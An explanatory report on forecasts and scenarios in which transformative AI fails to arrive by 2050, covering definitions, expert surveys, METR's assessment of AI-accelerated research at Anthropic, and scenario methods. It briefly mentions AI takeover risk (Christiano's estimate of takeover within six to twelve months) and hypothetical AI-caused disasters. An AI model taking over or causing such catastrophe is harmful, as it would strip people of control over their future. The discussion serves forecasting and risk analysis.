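# How transformative AI might fail to arrive by 2050: technical difficulty, coordinated regulation and catastrophe

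## What counts as transformative AI, and what "not by 2050" means

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In recent years, predicted arrival dates for advanced AI have moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that prediction markets and models of computing trends point to roughly human-level AI in the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years.

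In the no-TAI outcome, TAI has not arrived by the end of 2050, whatever the reason. TAI might prove too hard to build by then, even if nobody delays it and no catastrophe interrupts the work (the hard-AI scenario). Governments might agree on controls that hold AI below the transformative level through 2050 (regulatory stabilisation). Or a shock such as a war, pandemic or economic collapse might set AI development back beyond 2050 (the catastrophe scenario). How likely each scenario looks depends a good deal on how one defines "transformative" and "arrived", and people use both words loosely.

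### The original definition

The term in this sense comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a rough definition and a detailed one. The rough definition covers AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The detailed definition lists three kinds of AI, any one of which is enough:

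- AI scientists: systems that could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI workers: systems that could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

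The rough definition depends only on what happens to the world. The detailed one depends partly on what a system can do, because a system could pass the AI-worker test on the day its developers finish it, before anyone outside the company has used it. Karnofsky conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other, but thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too. Whether it would is one of the main disagreements about 2050.

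Neither definition requires a humanlike mind, or even broad ability. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, but is poor at much else.

*Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) complains that some writers use the term for changes on the scale of electricity or the internet, and others for something more drastic. Open Philanthropy meant the more drastic kind. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The shift after the industrial revolution is far larger than anything else on the chart, including the effects of the Black Death, both world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. By this standard,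 an AI boom as important as electrification would not count as transformative.

### Related milestones, and three stages that forecasts run together

Few forecasts are about TAI itself. Most concern a neighbouring milestone, and four of these come up again and again.

Expert surveys are usually about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has two definitions. Sarma and colleagues give an older one, AI that does most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, but elsewhere describe the survey version as machines that outperform humans at every task. The second is much more demanding, because a system could match a typical human in most professions and still do worse than people at some tasks.

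Full automation of labour is the point at which machines can take over all occupations. Sarma and colleagues treat it as requiring both ability and economic deployment. The AI researchers in the largest recent survey put it 69 years later than HLMI.

*AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as an AI that can fully automate AI research and development. Its "research taste", meaning its judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them, matches that of the best human researcher. A company would rather rely on such AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. An earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, is reached when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

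Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a much higher standard than the older wording of HLMI because it compares AI with the best specialist in each field.

A SAR could exist inside one company for a year without changing the rest of the world. To account for this, Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability *exists* when some system first has it, probably within the company that built it. It is in *deployment* once widely used products and workflows include it. *Societal transformation* begins when it has a measurable and significant effect on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics. HLMI, SAR and TED-AI belong to the first stage, and TAI, by the rough definition, belongs to the third.

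The gaps between stages can be long. Electricity raised productivity in American manufacturing only two to four decades after manufacturers first adopted it. The lags may be shorter for AI, because software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. But a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

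### Training compute, effective compute and orders of magnitude

Forecasters also track the inputs to AI, because they are easier to count than abilities. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Researchers count these in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication) and compare totals in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ FLOP is three orders of magnitude, a thousandfold increase. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, it grows by an order of magnitude in about a year and a half.

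Better algorithms do the same work as more hardware. If a new training method reaches the old result with a tenth of the operations, algorithmic efficiency has risen by one order of magnitude. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a developer trained one model with 10²⁵ FLOP and now trains another with 10²⁷ FLOP, using algorithms ten times as efficient. The new model's effective compute is 10²⁸ FLOP, the amount the old algorithms would have needed to match its performance. Because the factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add. Hardware and spending contribute two and algorithms contribute one, for a total of three.

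The weak point is the phrase "do as well". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later forecast from the AI Futures Project, concedes that effective compute is meaningless without a chosen measure of capability for judging two models equal. A method might cut the compute needed for coding by a factor of ten but for another task by only a factor of two. The same update calls the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught". Effective compute is still the most convenient unit for estimating how far away TAI is, but a requirement stated in FLOP is only as reliable as FLOP is at predicting what the resulting system can do.

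### The world of 2026 against the definition

Sarma and colleagues report that a common measure of TAI is a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. Growth of 3% a year would rise to about 30%, and output would double in under three years.

Nothing like this is happening in the United States, where much of the AI industry is. The US economy grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). That is strong, but growth was 2.2% in the previous quarter and 0.2% at the end of 2025. Even if 4.3% growth lasted, output would take more than sixteen years to double.

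Some of that growth comes from AI, though largely from building it. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that computer investment rose at a 37.4% annual rate in the government's first estimate for the quarter, while imports of chips and other AI-related goods pulled overall growth down. Spending on data centres adds to output even if the models they run never make anyone more productive.

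Output per hour worked is a better test. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, puts third-quarter growth in this measure at 4.9% annualised, the fastest since 2020. Over the full year it rose 2.4%, compared with an average of 2.2% since 1947. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This may be an early sign of automation, but labour's share changes for other reasons too, and hours worked still rose slightly over the year.

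These figures all concern the third stage, so they don't measure what AI can do. On ability, AI in 2026 is closer to the bar. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 equals human experts in research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers. AI has probably gone furthest in coding, where the update's estimates of how much it speeds up engineers range from a floor of about 1.04 times to the fourfold average that Anthropic's own staff reported in April. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates about twofold and thinks that fully automating the work corresponds to about twentyfold. If AI has not yet replaced programmers, it is hard to argue that it could do most of the world's jobs unaided.

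The one way to resist this conclusion is to count an impact that AI has more or less locked in by the target date, even if it is not yet visible, as Muehlhauser notes Open Philanthropy's own forecast did. The models of 2026 may already have locked in such an impact. Nobody can rule that out from a year of productivity data, just as nobody could have predicted the effects of electricity from the factory statistics of the 1880s.

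### Three imagined worlds of 2050

In the first world, AI outperforms every expert at every kind of work, but the economy grows at 3% a year. Many economists expect something close to this. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The economists forecast growth of 3.5% in 2050. They expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55%, which is a large change but has historical parallels. Other researchers disagree sharply. Karger and colleagues cite a review by Erdil and Besiroglu that gives about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

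In the second, a treaty holds AI at the level of top human experts while output doubles every year. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends roughly this kind of delay, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the plan caps growth at one doubling a year. This world has very strong regulation and no superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans), but it plainly has TAI. The treaty therefore would not count as regulatory stabilisation, which has to keep AI *below* the transformative level.

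In the third, AI caused a disaster some years ago and nobody develops it any more. Whether this counts as transformative AI depends on the size of the disaster. Karnofsky's wording doesn't require the transition to be good, so an AI that destroyed civilisation would be transformative. But Muehlhauser's chart puts the Black Death and the world wars well below the threshold, so an AI-enabled attack that killed tens of millions and frightened the world into giving up the technology would count as a no-TAI outcome.

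| Has it arrived by 2050? | AI beats all experts, growth 3% | Treaty at expert level, output doubles yearly | AI disaster ended development |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI, rough definition | No | Yes | Only if the disaster was itself on that scale |
| TAI, detailed definition | Yes, if AI costs about what workers do | Yes | Yes if AI passed any of the three tests first |
| HLMI | Yes | Yes on the older wording | Only if AI reached it first |
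| Full automation of labour | No, if it includes deployment | Only if machines do practically all jobs | Only if it came first |
| SAR | Yes | Yes, even if the treaty bans its use | Only if AI reached it first |
| TED-AI | Yes | Yes | Only if AI reached it first |

The two definitions of TAI give different answers for the first world. From here on, this report uses the rough definition. TAI has arrived if, by the end of 2050, a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution is visibly under way and AI is its main driver. The transition need not be complete, since the industrial revolution took generations. Tenfold faster growth is the clearest sign, but an equally large change in how people live or who holds power would also count, whether good or bad. An impact that AI has locked in but that nobody can yet see does not count, because no one could check it. This rule is a little strict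 for an AI finished in 2049, which would have little time to produce visible effects.

The first world is therefore a no-TAI outcome. If nobody tried to slow AI down, it belongs to the hard-AI scenario, even though the difficulty was in changing the economy.

It also follows that a forecast of TED-AI is not yet a forecast of TAI. TAI could come early, from a narrower system, or lag behind TED-AI by decades. Converting one forecast into the other takes two conditional probabilities (the probability of one thing given that another is true):

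P(no TAI) = P(no TED-AI) × P(no TAI given no TED-AI) + P(TED-AI) × P(no TAI given TED-AI)

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that someone gives TED-AI an 80% chance of existing by 2050. They think TAI is 90% likely to be missing without it, and that if TED-AI does arrive, there is a 10% chance the world will not yet have transformed. The probability of no TAI is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%, rather than the 20% that the TED-AI forecast alone would suggest. An economist who accepted the same TED-AI forecast but raised that 10% to 50% would get 58%.

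## How much probability forecasts leave for no transformative AI by 2050

Published forecasts put the probability of no transformative AI by 2050 anywhere from a few per cent to well over half. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but a lot of it arises because forecasters answer different questions.

Most forecasters give a median, the year by which they think a milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The probability that transformative AI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2050 matters more here. Two forecasters can share a median of 2035 while one puts that probability at 5% and the other at 30%.

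### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey ran in autumn 2023, two years before the final version appeared in a journal in October 2025. In aggregate, respondents gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. That leaves a slightly under 50% chance that HLMI does not arrive by 2050.

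They gave full automation of labour a 10% chance of arriving by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. This implies a 50% to 90% chance that it will not arrive by 2050, probably near the top of that range.

These two results are hard to reconcile, because machines that beat humans at every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to deployment, but the survey asks when all occupations will become automatable, not when employers will automate them. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, from the project that runs the survey, calls the two concepts similar and notes that the labour question also drew much later answers in 2016. People seem to give different answers when they picture jobs rather than tasks. If so, the survey is a poor guide to the tail, because a change of wording moves the tail probability by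 tens of percentage points.

Even the HLMI figure depends partly on the analysts' choices. Each respondent supplied only three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps take judgement. For example, if six people in ten give a 20% probability of no HLMI by 2050 and the other four give 90%, combining their answers by the mean gives 48%, while the median gives 20%.

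Researchers' median forecast for HLMI barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2059), then moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Forecasts have also moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which people who had also answered in 2016 shifted their median from 2062 to 2076.

A newer survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up the 2024 results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". At least one of its forecasts still seems to have been too late. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054, but that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

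### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

More recent figures come from a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also includes superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers answers from April and May 2026. The milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defines as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

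- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system exists. If that does happen, the median date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The institute's headline gives 2050 as the experts' median forecast. This makes AGI sound closer than the numbers do, because the 2050 date applies only within the 80%:

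P(AGI by 2050) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

That leaves about a 60% chance of no transformative AI by 2050, and the overall chance of its arrival does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. Multiplying the two medians is only approximate, because the person at the median on one question may not be at the median on the other. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047, which leaves slightly under 60%.

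Agreement among panellists may also lag behind the technology. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* makes a related criticism of another of the panel's questions, which asked respondents to predict what share of panellists would later describe progress as "rapid". The institute treated their answers as the probability of rapid progress.

The same panel answered a question that is closer to TAI than any AGI forecast, because it is about AI's effects on the world. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the writer and forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at Level 7, electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would reach Level 9 but no higher by 2040, and an 11% chance that it would reach Level 10. If Level 9 and above counts as TAI, the chance of TAI by 2040 is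 35%, which leaves at most 65% for no TAI by 2050. Superforecasters' figures for the two levels add up to 31.5%. Both groups had raised their expectations since the summer of 2025, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts.

Forecasting platforms give earlier dates, but often only as a median. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates on Metaculus, a site where volunteers make and update predictions, fell from 50 years away to five years away, counting from 2025, even under criteria that include robotics. These estimates give very little information about the probability of no transformative AI by 2050.

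### Individual and model-based forecasts

Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is one of the few personal forecasts that include probabilities for late arrival. He gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He attributes the chance of a later date mainly to "a residual uncertainty that maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything". He also gives an even chance that the "diffusion gap", the time from AI that could do 90% of those jobs to AI that actually does half of them, will last ten years or more. If AI became capable of 90% of those jobs in the early 2040s, it could easily not be doing half of them by 2050, so his figures imply a higher chance of no TAI by 2050 than of no AGI.

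The AI Futures Project uses a model instead. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August 2026, describes a simple version for predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo puts AI's current speed-up for engineers at twofold and equates full automation with a twentyfold speed-up. His median estimate is that the gain over working without AI, which is the speed-up minus 1, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

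That date would fall after 2050 only if the doubling time were nearly six years, about fourteen times as long as Kokotajlo's estimate. Any probability left for dates after 2050 therefore has to come from the chance that the trend will break, rather than from a slightly slower trend, and the project's forecasters disagree about how likely a break is. Kokotajlo was 90% confident of an Automated Coder by April 2030, Brendan Halstead by January 2050, and Eli Lifland by October 2070. Lifland's median was January 2030, so he expected coding automation within four years but gave a more than 10% chance that it would take over 24.

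| Forecast | Date | Milestone | Left beyond 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | HLMI | Slightly under 50% |
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Full automation of labour | 50–90% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, by panel agreement | About 60% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | Impact on the scale of agriculture | At most 65% |
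| Astral Codex Ten | Undated | AI able to do 90% of knowledge work | Under 25% |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Well under 10% |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 10% |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Over 10% |

The last three rows are for the Automated Coder, the easiest milestone in the table. SAR and TED-AI come later, so the same forecasters must think each is at least as likely not to arrive by 2050. The same is probably true of TAI. No forecast in the table is as sceptical as a 2023 estimate that put the chance of TAI by 2043 at under 1%.

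### METR's estimate that progress has doubled

In November 2026 many forecasters moved their dates sharply earlier. The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

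Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mainly uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines performance on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025.

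The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is not real, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative.

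It is also unclear how long the fast pace will last. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The gain from these models could be a one-off. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that progress will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's figures show no such slowdown up to October 2026, and its researchers found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

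A doubling may sound modest, but it implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates how much larger:

1. AI researchers speed up only one of the two factors in effective compute, algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency and training compute used to contribute equally and training compute grows as before, efficiency has to improve three times as fast for the total to grow twice as fast. Cotra allows a range of two to three.
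2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close. But they may well exaggerate, and the second step depends on a simple model of research that nobody has tested under these conditions. Cotra worries that the process compounds, because better models speed up researchers, who build better models sooner. A naive extrapolation then reaches superintelligence within a year.

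### The AI Futures Project moves to 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a SAR, an AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers, in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had a median forecast for SAR of around the end of 2028. The group gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

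They interpret METR's numbers as an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, roughly 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9. In August, Kokotajlo had forecast a less than 4% chance of this by November, and the other two had forecast an even lower chance.

The forecasters reached about the same date by several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated give late 2027, and employees' own estimates of their speed-up give mid-2028. The forecasters also kept only the simulated futures from their existing model that had a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, and found a median of February 2027.

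This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on what happened at one company over the past year. The last method is especially unreliable, because if an event happens that a model gave a less than 4% chance, the model is probably wrong somewhere, and the few simulations that happened to match may be wrong too. The forecasters accept that their model failed and say they have not settled why.

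In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), a widely read commentator on AI, says the updates go in the right direction but puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, even without any slowdown. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and notes that small changes in an exponential trend can move the date a lot. He also asks why anyone needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

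If SAR arrives in 2027, the hard-AI scenario becomes less likely but remains possible. It would then depend on how long it takes to get from SAR to TED-AI, which is disputed, and from TED-AI to a transformed economy.

### Timelines that assume nobody slows down

Lifland and colleagues make their forecast of SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* likewise gives dates conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible. The surveys of AI researchers ask respondents to suppose that science continues "without major negative disruption", which excludes a world war and arguably a strict treaty.

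Such forecasts are about how hard AI is to build. They bear on the hard-AI scenario and leave out regulatory stabilisation and catastrophe altogether. To get from one to the other, let *h* be the probability that TAI fails to arrive by 2050 if nothing interferes, and *d* the probability that regulation or catastrophe delays it past 2050:

P(no TAI) = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *h*

With made-up values of 10% for *h* and 15% for *d*, the result is 23.5%, more than double what the timeline alone would suggest.

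Forecasters consider a slowdown possible even when they leave it out of their forecasts. Lifland and colleagues use part of their update to urge companies to pause. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Restricting one release falls far short of keeping AI below the transformative level for 24 years.

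The institute's question about AGI, as published, has no such condition, so the 60% should cover delays of every kind. Delays alone would explain the gap between this figure and Halstead's 10% only if the experts put *d* at about 56%, which seems far too high. Most of the gap must come from the harder milestone, or from disagreement about how difficult AI is.

### How much a poor record should shrink the tail

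Todd scored a range of forecasts against what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Nearly everyone underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic: developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Some of the misses were large. In August 2025 Todd himself predicted, more boldly than most forecasters, that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

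If these groups underestimated progress up to 2026, they may also be underestimating it up to 2050. If progress were consistently twice as fast as the institute's experts expected, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 would bring the progress they expected by 2074. Their figures imply a 60% to 80% chance of AGI by 2074, so the chance of no AGI by 2050 would fall from 60% to between 20% and 40%.

That is probably too big a correction, partly because the misses are not independent. Todd attributes much of his own error to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a forecast between the faster and slower trends, and anyone who did the same would have been too low on every benchmark at once. Todd had fixed this by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

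Forecasts about the economy also held up. Most people expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. This was easy to predict, so it is weak evidence of the forecasters' skill. But TAI is defined by its effects on the world, and there is no reason in the record so far to think that forecasters expect those effects too late.

The bigger problem is that 18 months is about 6% of the time between early 2025 and the end of 2050. Many explanations of why TAI might not arrive are consistent with very fast progress in 2026. Alexander's list includes a worldwide shortage of computing power from about 2028, and the possibility that AI is harder to improve at the top of the human range, where there is less training data. A forecaster who believed either explanation would have expected roughly the benchmark scores that Todd reports.

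Suppose that in early 2025 someone gave a 30% probability to no transformative AI by 2050, split equally between futures in which progress is slow throughout and futures in which it is fast for some years and then stalls. Suppose also that the progress since then was a quarter as likely in the slow futures as in all the others. The probability of the slow futures then falls from 15% to about 4%, while that of the stalled futures rises slightly, to 17%, because the probabilities must still add up to one. The total probability of no transformative AI by 2050 falls from 30% to 21%, and the stalled futures make up four-fifths of it.

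## How to build scenarios in which transformative AI does not arrive

Scenarios are a way of working out what would stall AI, and without some idea of that, it is hard to judge how likely a stall is. Unlike a forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome, a scenario describes one way the world might reach it, usually without giving a probability.

Planners find scenarios useful because they can prepare for an event without agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues compare advanced AI to a crisis over Taiwan, which governments should plan for even if they think it improbable. They also name five things that could cause another "AI winter", a long period of little progress: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or government regulation. They do not work out how any of these would unfold.

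According to *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019), scenario planning began at RAND in the 1960s and spread through industry after the oil company Shell started using it successfully in the 1970s. Planners want a handful of varied futures to test their policies against. But if scenarios are used to divide up a probability, they must cover every possibility and must not overlap.

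### Working backwards from a fixed outcome

One way to build a scenario is to assume that AI has not transformed the world by the end of 2050, then work out what could have happened. In one scenario, a pandemic in the early 2030s kills many researchers, interrupts the supply of chips and drains research budgets. In another, AI causes a frightening accident. The US, the EU and China respond with strict controls and press other countries to adopt them, so research continues only slowly.

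The method is to start from the outcome, no TAI by 2050, think of something that could have caused it, and then trace that cause forward to check that it leads there. The last step is the most demanding. If TAI would otherwise have arrived in 2035, a pandemic would have to delay the field by more than fifteen years, and closing laboratories for three years would be far too little. Regulatory controls would have to stay in force through every change of government until 2050.

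The exercise gives no evidence about how likely the outcome is, because the outcome is fixed at the start and an imaginative writer can invent a history that leads to almost anything.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) applies the method to a different outcome, in which AI has gone very badly. It sorts possible histories into families, such as catastrophic misuse, and notes that the families are not mutually exclusive. The overlap does no harm when the purpose is to find dangers to guard against, but adding up the families' probabilities would double-count any future that belongs to two of them.

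### Combining a few uncertainties

Morphological analysis starts from the present instead. The analyst picks a few important uncertainties, lists the values each could take, forms every combination and throws out the ones that make no sense. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used this method for a 2025 study of advanced AI:

1. Its staff listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI policy, investment or safety research.
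2. They cut the list to nine, looking for factors that do not depend heavily on one another. One is whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries, including the US and China, have a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.
3. They treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations.
4. They discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policymakers.
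5. They grouped the rest into about ten types of future and revised these with the help of twenty outside experts.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* arranges five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. Each scenario has two endings.

In the fourth step, the staff mostly checked pairs and triplets of answers, which is quicker than judging whole futures. Nine yes-or-no questions produce only 144 pairs of answers, and ruling out one pair removes a quarter of all combinations. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of what human technology might look like from space in the future, does this more formally, scoring each pair from 0 (inconsistent) to 3 (highly consistent).

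Discarding combinations makes slow progress look much rarer. The think tank ruled out futures in which the US and China race for AI supremacy but AI cannot speed up research, because it thought governments would not treat such AI as an urgent security matter. It also ruled out futures in which AI cannot speed up research and nobody knows how to make very capable AI share its developers' goals, because that problem matters less if AI stays weak. AI fails to speed up research in half of the original 512 combinations, but in only 64 of the 320 that remain, or a fifth. The second cut was not based on likelihood, and it removes some of the most ordinary ways AI could fall short of expectations.

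The second step causes a different problem because it can remove events that would keep TAI from arriving. The think tank dropped a global economic crisis and a Chinese move against Taiwan as too far "upstream", meaning that they matter mainly through their effects on other factors. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe different states of the world, but scenarios in which TAI does not arrive also need to explain why.

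The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses a similar method. Officials drew up the original set in 2023, starting from five uncertainties with two extremes each. They cut the resulting 32 combinations to 13, and experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative. The 2026 revision has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation.

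Progress slows in two of the five new scenarios. Both score 1 for capability, and in both, AI in 2030 writes nearly all code but cannot fully automate AI research. Progress slows in "Slow Burn" because computing power and data are limited and current model designs have weaknesses. It slows in "Open Frontier" because a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. A forecaster who looked only at capability would treat the two scenarios as the same, even though the slowdown in "Open Frontier" comes from a shock that might pass rather than from technical difficulty.

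Neither organisation assigns likelihoods to its scenarios. Two slowdown scenarios out of five do not imply a 40% chance of a slowdown, because the experts who chose the original scenarios were voting for a varied set.

### Sorting futures by cause

The three-way split sorts futures by whether difficulty, government controls or catastrophe keeps TAI from arriving. It covers nearly all such futures because the hard-AI scenario includes every obstacle that is neither deliberate nor catastrophic, even those nobody has thought of yet.

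*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) describes twenty ways in which the world might lack AI that does nearly all valuable work for what human workers cost by 2043. Twelve are forms of the technical difficulty scenario, such as AI that is too unreliable or too expensive to replace workers. Five are catastrophes. The other three involve deliberate restraint, which governments impose in only one case.

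A voluntary pause by AI companies fits neither the hard-AI scenario, which requires that nobody deliberately delays AI, nor regulatory stabilisation, which requires governments to cause the delay. A pause lasting until 2050 would almost certainly need government backing at some point, because it would have to bind companies that do not exist yet. Even if governments never step in, it makes most sense to count the pause as regulatory stabilisation, because people who could build transformative AI are choosing not to.

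Overlaps are harder. The best way to settle them is to ask whether TAI would have arrived by 2050 without the event in question.

An investment crash can belong to either the hard-AI scenario or the catastrophe scenario, depending on its cause. If investors leave because AI products disappoint, the crash is a symptom of technical difficulty, and the scenario is hard AI. If a worldwide depression with other causes wipes out funding for AI that was otherwise on course, the scenario is catastrophe. "Slow Burn" is a hard-AI scenario because, although AI share prices fall in 2028, the market has mostly recovered by 2030 and the technical limits remain.

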